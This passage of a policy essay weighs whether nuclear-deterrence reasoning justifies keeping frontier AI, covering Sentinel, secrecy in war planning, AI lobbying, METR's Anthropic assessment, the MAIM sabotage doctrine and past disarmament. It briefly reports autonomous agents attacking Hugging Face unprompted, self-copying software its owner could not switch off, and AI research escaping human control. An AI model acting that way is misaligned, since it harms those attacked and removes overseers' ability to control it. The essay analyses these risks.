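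In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's cost growth had exceeded a legal limit. That July the Pentagon estimated the total at about $141 billion, 81 per cent more than in 2020. Much of the increase came from the launch facilities rather than the missile. The law required the Pentagon to end the programme or certify, among other things, that no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement. The Pentagon certified the programme and told the Air Force to restructure it. Because the test only compares ways of meeting an existing requirement, a force without land-based missiles, such as Carter's, could never pass it. In late 2026 the Minuteman III was still the country's only land-based missile.

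Senators from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, which host the missiles, and from Utah, where the Air Force manages and repairs them, have long worked together to protect the force. They would probably support replacing the missiles whatever the strategic case, so their support is poor evidence for or against that case. The share of warheads an attacker would have to use on the missiles is the same whoever calculates it.

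### A small circle of planners

Outsiders can check that arithmetic because the numbers of silos and warheads are public, but they can check much less about the war plan. Nolan's Brookings book on the 1994 review describes how a small number of officers and civilians planned nuclear operations, and how the core reasons behind their plans "have not been subject to wide debate". Congress voted for weapons without asking how many the plan needed, and few members questioned why the country required exactly 100 MX missiles or 100 B-1 bombers.

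Elected officials who asked about nuclear plans got little information. When Kerrey was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, he repeatedly asked for a briefing on the nuclear target plan and never got one. An officer who carried the president's nuclear briefcase recalled that each president from Johnson to Carter had only one briefing on its contents, before taking office.

Civilians inside the Pentagon also met resistance. In the Reagan administration, political appointees drafted detailed targeting guidance. General Jack Merritt, then director of the Joint Staff, recalled that military officers cut it heavily. He called targeting "the family jewels" and said the Joint Chiefs rebuffed outsiders who interfered.

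Defenders of this system can point out that an enemy would benefit from knowing the plan. Russell Dougherty, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces in the 1970s, argued that visible disagreement among leaders about nuclear aims could also endanger national cohesion. The political theorist Robert Dahl, whose idea of "guardianship" Nolan borrows, thought secrecy only partly explained why a few people decide nuclear strategy. He believed the main reason was that democratic procedures work badly for very complex questions.

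The officials responsible for nuclear weapons did sometimes correct outdated policy. In February 1996 the head of Strategic Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told Clinton that the military could not carry out his existing orders with the 3,000–3,500 warheads allowed under START II. Those orders dated from 1981 and required forces able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. The government changed the aim to deterring such a war. But the two officers raised the problem because the number of warheads was falling, and they did so more than four years after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. The officials who revised the orders also excluded senior arms control staff at the State Department.

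Secrecy makes a justification harder to test but no less likely to be true. Planners refuse to show their plans whether their reasons are good or bad, so outsiders can't tell the difference.

### Money and the China argument

The financial stakes in frontier AI are now much larger than Sentinel's. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The economist Jason Furman estimated that month that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom had raised American GDP by about 0.6 per cent. A long pause in AI development would therefore hurt investors, construction firms and a government that wants growth, as well as the companies' founders.

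AI companies have put the race with China at the centre of their lobbying. Transformer documents this, drawing on a forthcoming paper that its reporter co-wrote. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that America must win the AI war. He had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the data analysis company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

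People have cited competition with China to justify AI regulation, deregulation and military contracts. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Amodei argued for stricter export controls on chips because China might develop powerful AI first. The Biden administration adopted such controls, and the Trump administration continued to emphasize the race while reversing much of its predecessor's AI policy. A lawmaker who accepts that China is a serious rival still has to ask which of these policies would help.

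Self-interest does not prove insincerity either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy to beat China. Soon afterwards he launched a fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if politicians believe him. But someone who sincerely believed the expansion was coming would also buy those shares, so the fund may have followed from the belief.

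Critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That foundation also funded work at two research organisations that seem to have influenced Biden's policy on chips, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Readers who are sceptical of Wang's claims because of his contracts should be equally sceptical of Transformer's conclusions. That scepticism need not extend to the advertisement, the contracts and the testimony, which are public records.

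A claim deserves little weight if the speaker would probably make it whether or not it were true. Suppose a senator puts the chance that China is within six months of the American frontier at 40 per cent. A company that gains from saying so would say it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. The claim should raise the senator's estimate only to about 41 per cent. Now suppose the company instead says that China is far behind, which hurts its case for subsidies. If the company is ten times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the senator's estimate that China is more than six months behind should rise from 60 per cent to about 94 per cent.

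By this standard, one of the most informative statements about nuclear planning came from General George Lee Butler, a former head of Strategic Command, who in 1996 began to publicly question the safety and wisdom of nuclear operations. He was criticising the work of his own career. But he had already retired and could no longer lose a command for speaking out, and his testimony was still one expert's judgement.

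### What outsiders can check in AI companies

People rarely make statements against their own interest, so governments and investors also need people who can look inside the companies. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers go faster.

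METR was in a better position than Kerrey had been, because its staff saw the evidence. Readers of the assessment were no better placed than he was, and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic's reason for removing material is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research would be useful to rivals. But the removals also protect a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell which consideration determined what was removed. METR separately said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

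Anthropic gave investors a similar assurance. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a speed-up. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A company about to sell shares might gain from suggesting that its progress was speeding up, but might lose if the threshold led to costly precautions. These opposing incentives make the statement hard to dismiss as marketing, but nobody outside the company can check an expectation about models that do not yet exist.

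Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

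The public facts do not show who is right. A company can enforce a legitimate confidentiality rule fairly, or use it to silence people. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues have become less willing to speak openly, METR will learn less from them, even if OpenAI acted properly.

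## Whether deterrence is a sound reason for keeping frontier AI

An outsider who can see inside an AI company still needs a standard for judging the reasons it gives. For deterrence, strategists developed one over decades of working out what nuclear deterrence requires. Some people argue that a country needs frontier AI to deter attacks, which is a reason to keep it. Others argue that rivals can deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, which is mostly a reason to hold frontier AI back.

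### What nuclear deterrence needs

A nuclear threat deters because a potential attacker knows how terrible retaliation would be, believes the defender would carry it out, cannot destroy the defender's forces first, and cannot attack anonymously. AI capabilities meet some of these conditions better than others.

Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but no government can say as clearly what its AI would do to an attacker. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion. The nearest AI equivalent is a cyberattack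 on power or water systems, but demonstrating one shows the rival which flaw to repair, and keeping it secret leaves the rival with less to fear.

The threat also has to be believable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If that threat has worked, nuclear weapons deterred the attackers, so the example is no reason to keep frontier AI. Few attackers would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to a smaller attack.

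It is less clear whether frontier AI could survive a first strike. An owner can copy a model file to many places, so an attacker could hardly destroy every copy. But a copy is useless without computers to run it, and large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes one way round this, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy cut off or killed the government. Software that copies itself across networks could survive almost any first strike, but for the same reason its owner might be unable to switch it off.

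Radar and satellites show where a missile came from, but cyberattacks are easier to disguise. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect advanced AI to imitate another country's coding style and communications. They add that an attack by many autonomous agents may have no clear operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a known company, but nobody had told them to attack, so there was no decision to attack that a threat of punishment could have influenced.

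Frontier AI adds little to the threat of retaliation for a country that already has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a large AI advantage would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. To disarm it, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys, choose at random among its options and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry, however, that AI could help locate missiles and submarines, and that a government might panic if it merely believed a rival could do this.

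Frontier AI has a stronger claim as a defence than as a threat. In deterrence by punishment, a defender threatens to retaliate, while in deterrence by denial, the defender makes an attack likely to fail. Denial does not require the defender to know who the attacker is. No attacker can use the flaws that the makers of Firefox fixed after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview. This is a sound reason to keep frontier models as long as the newest ones find flaws that older ones miss and attackers are close to having the same capability. But an ally or supplier can give defenders access to such a model, so this reason does not require every developer to stay at the frontier.

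### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The main attempt to apply the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They warned in a paper that an outright bid to win the AI war would invite sabotage, though Wang had urged Trump to win it in his advertisement only months earlier.

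Hendrycks and Khoja set out the argument in steps.

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons far faster than its rivals, and might even become able to disable their nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises of peaceful use, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. This could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. It could also leave nobody in control of the result.
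4. Rivals can stop such a project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, the companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips.
5. Each state therefore expects the others to sabotage any attempt, and none makes one.

To make this deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on what would provoke sabotage, use mild forms of it first, and allow inspections. They also advise against protecting data centres so heavily that it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

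Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a state could retaliate after an attack or whether the victim could identify the saboteur, because a developer who expects sabotage from anyone has reason to hold back.

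This also limits what MAIM can justify. A government that relies on it needs spies, ways of damaging data centres, and perhaps models that are good at finding weaknesses in a rival's software. It does not need to lead in AI, and the proposal is meant to prevent bids for an overwhelming lead. Its proponents also recommend that the United States use AI to become more competitive, but that is a separate part of their strategy and needs its own evidence.

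### How strong the threat of sabotage has to be

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country values winning at 100, that its project costs 1, and that holding back is worth 0 because the rival will then hold back too. If *q* is the probability that sabotage ends the project for good, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) − 1, which is below zero only when *q* is above 0.99. If winning is worth only 10, *q* has to be above 0.9. The proponents of MAIM describe the prize as world domination, so by their premise sabotage has to be almost certain to work to deter racing.

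The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier development, doubts that deterrence would be a sound reason for keeping frontier AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to the last undamaged version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries continued, but more slowly.

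A rival can make up the shortfall by threatening damage outside the AI project. If *q* is 0.9 and winning is worth 100, racing is worth 9, so the threat has to lower its value by at least that much. But MIRI warns that this approach, deterrence by punishment, is much more likely to end in uncontrolled escalation. The racing country's own fear of losing control of its AI could deter it with less risk. If it sees an even chance of losing control of what it builds, and fears that as much as it wants to win, success is worth nothing to it and no threat is needed.

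Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined country. That country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. If the main goal is more time for safety work, two projects that keep slowing each other down are a partial success.

### Seeing the line before a rival crosses it

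Deterrence also requires both sides to know which act will bring a response. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. MIRI adds that making a model better at programming in general also makes it better at AI research, and that developers can add abilities to a model after training it. An ordinary commercial product could therefore be a short step from the forbidden activity.

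Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research is a clear enough line, and that in most projections superintelligence follows it by months or years, long enough for a rival to act. They also think some vagueness helps, since no country seems eager to test exactly which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response.

Events since then have favoured the critics on this point. In 2026, METR had Anthropic's cooperation and internal data and could still only estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make that judgement without such access, while the human share of the work shrank month by month. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the reasoning circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet without them it could not see whether its rival had crossed the line that would trigger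 the sabotage.

MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Outsiders can observe both, so the limit would be easier to enforce, but it would also delay medical and commercial uses of AI.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American data centre, because the United States might respond to a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. They also argue that people now see training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable, and that this view would have to change for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

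Their reply is a plausible forecast, but it does not make the threat credible today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out the danger in the interim, when one government has accepted the rules and the other has not heard of them. They also expect AI companies to get better at resisting hackers and spies, partly by using AI to find their own weaknesses. If the companies succeed, a rival's only means of sabotage would be missiles.

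Rehman and colleagues worried that poor intelligence could lead a state to strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but argue that the race for superintelligence creates it with or without MAIM. They are partly right, because states would have a motive for sabotage even without MAIM, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could make them readier to use it.

Some RAND researchers have instead proposed making AI systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for strengthening the AI ecosystem to withstand attacks, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War rivalry. This is the closest AI equivalent of a second-strike force, and it conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*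 combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

The premise that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest is also in doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single improvement may be decisive, and that a country might need to be many steps ahead before it could overpower the others. RAND has argued that a country that loses the race could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies on automated research turning a small lead into a large one, but nobody has yet automated research fully enough to settle the question.

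### When the deterrence arguments would lapse

Each of these arguments depends on conditions that could fail.

| Argument | What it depends on | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep frontier AI to threaten retaliation | No other force already deters the same attack | Nuclear or conventional forces deter it anyway, as they probably do for large attacks on nuclear-armed states |
| Keep frontier AI to make attacks fail | The newest models find flaws that older ones miss | Older or freely available models protect systems equally well |
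| Threaten sabotage because a small lead could become decisive | Automated research widens the gap between countries | Research speeds up and rivals still keep pace |
| Threaten sabotage because it would work | Frontier training needs large, exposed data centres | Developers can train on scattered or well-protected computers |
| Threaten sabotage because rivals would have time | Outsiders can detect automated research months before superintelligence | A developer gets there before anyone notices |

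The conditions for MAIM look the least durable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so they think MAIM could slow the most advanced projects for a while but not stop them permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja also present MAIM as temporary, lasting "some years" until states have a more stable arrangement that they can verify. They come closer to stating when their justification would expire than most defenders of nuclear weapons have, but they do not say how anyone would know that the time had come.

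Another defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if they were confident that the gap between them would stay small throughout. The commenter wanted states to stay vulnerable as the technology changed, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power concentrated. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences, which left both open to attack. Restoring a condition by agreement is more honest than ignoring its failure, but MAIM could then last as long as governments were willing to maintain its conditions.

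### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Whether a stale reason survives depends partly on the capability itself, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that affect this.

Frontier AI earns money and has civilian uses, while a government has to justify the money it spends on keeping a warhead in each budget. A model with paying customers can outlast every security argument for it without anyone having to admit that those arguments have failed. Civilian and military AI are also often the same system, according to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, so a country can't easily retire one and keep the other. On balance, this makes an outdated justification more likely to last, although officials could easily drop it because the product would pay for itself.

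Outdated reasons for keeping frontier AI also last because private companies hold it, and a parliament can't vote on a training run as it can on a missile. MIRI suggests that governments may leave companies alone for fear of hurting their own chance of winning the AI race, so that a national security argument protects decisions the government never made. Competition partly counters this, because customers, staff and investors can leave a company whose reasons they no longer believe.

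AI models go out of date within months, so a developer has to decide with each training run whether to continue. This gives it many more chances to reconsider than a government has with nuclear submarines, where the decision comes once in a generation. But the argument for staying ahead applies to the developer's position rather than to any one model, so it carries over unchanged to each new model. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that private decisions now shift the competitive balance within weeks and months. That pace leaves little time for a proper review. Outdated reasons for racing will therefore probably last longer than outdated reasons for keeping a particular model, which should disappear quickly.

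AI also has no stable stopping point. A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities gains little from more warheads, and McNamara's staff could use this to argue against the Air Force's larger plan. North Korea deters invasion with an arsenal a small fraction of the size of America's. Nobody has defined how much AI capability would be enough, so a developer can always describe the next model as necessary. This is probably the strongest reason to expect outdated justifications to last longer for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

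Copying and theft weaken the case for deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that specialists rate AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, where level five can withstand a powerful state's most determined efforts. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one. If a lead disappears every few months because others copy it, it is hard to argue that it deters anyone. Warheads, unlike models, cannot be copied over a network. The danger is that officials will respond to each theft by calling for faster development instead of asking what the lead is worth.

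### Research and politics built on the nuclear comparison

Researchers have drawn on nuclear history for several purposes besides deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 English-language works, in academic databases and on the web, that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain to recommend ways of governing AI. The works address four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. MAIM belongs to the international security group, where researchers mostly agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general technology and not a particular weapon.

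Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings from policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals seem thinkable. The selection of works probably favors this conclusion somewhat. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case, so writers who rejected the comparison were less likely to be counted.

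The review also reports serious limits. History cannot show what would have happened under a different policy, there has been only one nuclear age to learn from, and the surviving record may be biased. The best comparison may also change faster than researchers can study it. Earlier works looked mainly at the 1940s, when scientists were first trying to control the bomb, while more recent ones often look at the treaties and inspections of later decades. None of the four problem areas covers why governments kept their weapons after the original reasons had gone, the part of nuclear history most relevant to an established AI industry.

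Politicians who compare AI to nuclear weapons have mostly invoked the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on it to acquire artificial general intelligence, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command and control as three aspects of the nuclear comparison that analysts have neglected. Gibbons wants the government to have the time and space to deal with threats from advanced AI, which a crash programme would make harder.

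Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that people might eventually misuse to harm millions. The harm from a model would be less immediate, but in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgement. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race.

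The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for people who say that America must build advanced AI before China does, since work on the bomb continued after the project's leaders had stopped fearing a German one. Anyone who wants to repeat the project should say in advance what evidence about China would lead them to slow down.

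## Weapons that were given up when the reason for them failed

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon once the reason for it no longer held. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. South Africa dismantled its atomic bombs in 1990 and 1991, just before Washington and Moscow began withdrawing most of their short-range nuclear weapons. In early 1976 Congress closed Safeguard, the only American missile defence of its time, less than five months after it became fully operational.

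### American biological weapons

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, when it feared that Germany or Japan might use such weapons first. After the war it kept the weapons largely so that it could answer a biological attack in kind. This justification depended on the condition that an enemy might use biological weapons, and on the claim that the threat of an American biological attack would deter it.

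The US biological weapons programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years when President Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who was then defending multiple warheads before the Senate, had asked for a review in the spring of 1969, and Nixon ordered a government-wide one that May.

Officials found that biological weapons added little to the deterrence nuclear weapons already provided. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option, but Nixon overruled them. He renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, though it continued research on defences.

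The United States gave up its biological weapons even though the Soviet Union could still have mounted a biological attack. The argument for keeping them as a deterrent failed because they added almost nothing to the threat of nuclear retaliation. General Cartwright applied the same reasoning in 2010 to the American nuclear bombs in Europe, but the bombs remained there.

Nixon's public explanation stressed that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable. Critics of the military suggested that giving them up was an easy way to answer protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over a 1968 nerve agent test in Utah that had killed thousands of sheep. Public anger may well explain why the review happened in 1969, but it doesn't explain the outcome well, because the protests were mainly about chemicals, and Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and went on using herbicides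 in Vietnam. A further motive was that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains if poorer states regard a cheap means of mass killing as illegitimate.

The Soviet government kept its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. It signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a much larger weapons effort. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes that President Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the programme had run throughout. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped.

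Nixon's reasoning for giving up biological weapons had never depended on the Soviet Union doing the same, so it still held when the Soviets cheated. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation against a Soviet biological attack. That threat is much weaker against an attacker nobody can identify, such as whoever mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, but American biological weapons would not have deterred that person either.

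### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Accounts differ on when the weapons work began. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that dates it to 1973. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, gave 1974, and Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the official change of aim later. Officials had first described the work as research into explosives for mining, so deterrence may itself have replaced an earlier justification.

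In 1977 South Africa prepared an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari desert but cancelled it under international pressure. The government feared that Soviet-backed forces would invade South Africa or Namibia, which it controlled, and in 1978 it adopted a three-stage strategy. According to the Nuclear Museum, the government would first deny that the programme existed. If the country came under threat, it would privately tell Western governments that it had the bomb, and as a last resort it would announce or test one. The plan relied less on deterring the Soviet Union than on alarming the United States into intervening.

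By 1989 the government had six devices and part of a seventh. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, estimates that each held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. A modified Buccaneer bomber could have carried them.

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon asked for a study of how to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. By Stumpf's account, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, de Klerk received a first report in November. On 26 February 1990 he ordered the destruction of the bombs. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the programme until March 1993. International inspectors confirmed that year that it had ended.

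De Klerk gave the order before the threat to South Africa had fully disappeared, though its disappearance is the usual explanation for his decision. NTI cites the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola, Namibia's independence, and the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* adds that Angola could not seriously threaten South Africa without Soviet and Cuban support. All three changes were completed after the order. Namibia became independent in March 1990, the last Cuban troops left in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. De Klerk had good grounds to expect the threat to disappear, because Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw and communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, but unlike ministers in London, he did not wait for certainty.

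Other people think he acted because of who would inherit the bombs. On 2 February 1990 he legalised the African National Congress, the main movement against white rule, and on 11 February he released its leader, Nelson Mandela. The order to destroy the weapons came 15 days later. The government also destroyed about 12,000 documents. South African History Online reports that people later explained this as a way to stop a successor government from rebuilding the technology.

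The best evidence for this view is that the government burned the documents. If it had only stopped needing its bombs, it would have had a reason to keep the drawings, which cost nothing to store and would have shortened the time needed to rebuild. Burning them makes more sense if it feared whoever might rebuild the bombs. But it could also have burned them to keep the designs from leaking abroad, and it kept the enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make, under international inspection.

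The government also expected to gain more from ending its isolation than from keeping the weapons. The fading threat probably made disarmament possible, but the coming change of government better explains why it was so fast and thorough. Secrecy also helped, because almost nobody knew about the bombs and so de Klerk faced no senators or veterans' groups who wanted to keep them.

### The withdrawals of 1991

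The Warsaw Pact's collapse removed the main reason for America's short-range nuclear weapons, but officials had begun to question some of them earlier. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his staff to study their usefulness. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the staff recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and because accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's policy staff strongly opposed this, especially its head, Paul Wolfowitz. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s.

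In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and for a time Washington didn't know who controlled the Soviet arsenal. In terms of the insurance formula, the chance of needing the short-range weapons had fallen and the expected harm from accidents had risen. In early September President Bush asked his advisers for proposals, and on 27 September he announced cuts deeper than Powell's staff or Scowcroft had suggested. So few people took part that the State Department was left out until the last moment.

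Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and Yeltsin confirmed them for Russia in January 1992. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, the main Soviet worry was control of the warheads in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Because both governments wanted the same thing for much the same reason, they did not need a formal treaty.

| | Short-range warheads, 1991 | Short-range warheads, 2001 | Reduction |
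|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 77 per cent |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 76–83 per cent |

These estimates, which Corin takes from the researcher Joshua Handler, imply a combined cut of between 16,900 and 23,600 warheads. The usual figure of 17,000 is near the bottom of that range. Neither country allowed inspections, so no one can be sure of the total. The United States said it had 850 warheads for the Lance missile and promised to eliminate them, but by 1997 it had dismantled 1,170.

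Sceptics argue that the cuts would have happened anyway. The United States had already retired nuclear landmines and some short-range missiles, and the Russian parliamentarian Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the Russian weapons would have become obsolete. The sceptics are probably right about many of the weapons, but their argument does not explain how quickly the cuts were made. Wolfowitz's resistance also suggests that the Pentagon would not have given up the artillery shells quickly on its own.

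The United States is bringing back one of these weapons, the nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile. The Navy took it off submarines by mid-1992 but stored the warheads because some people in the government insisted. The Obama administration called the missile "redundant" in 2010, and the Navy had retired it by 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration proposed a new one in 2018 on the grounds that the country needed "flexible and low-yield options". *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) reports that the Navy planned to spend $2 billion on the new missile in fiscal year 2026, up from $150 million the year before. The administration's request for the next year included nothing for it. Senator Deb Fischer complained in May that this endangered the 2032 deadline Congress had set, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer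 criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026).

### Safeguard's three reasons

From 1960 the Army asked to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down Soviet warheads. Robert McNamara kept refusing, partly because he thought the technology was not ready. In 1967 President Johnson overruled him, fearing that Republicans would use the next election to accuse the government of allowing an "ABM gap". China had just tested its first hydrogen bomb, so McNamara announced a thin defence, called Sentinel, against a small Chinese attack.

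Ten of Sentinel's fifteen areas were large cities, and people who lived there objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Nixon moved the sites away from cities in March 1969 and renamed the system Safeguard. In the list of aims that the U.S. Department of Defense quotes, protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack now came first, followed by defence against China and then against accidental launches.

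The equipment had barely changed. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) uses Nixon's archives to show that the system's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Henry Kissinger told Nixon that one group wanted to protect the silos and opposed any greater defence of cities because it would start an arms race. Another group saw the same system as a first step towards defending cities against the Soviet Union. Both groups could vote for Safeguard as long as nobody had to choose between these aims. In August 1969 it survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tied vote.

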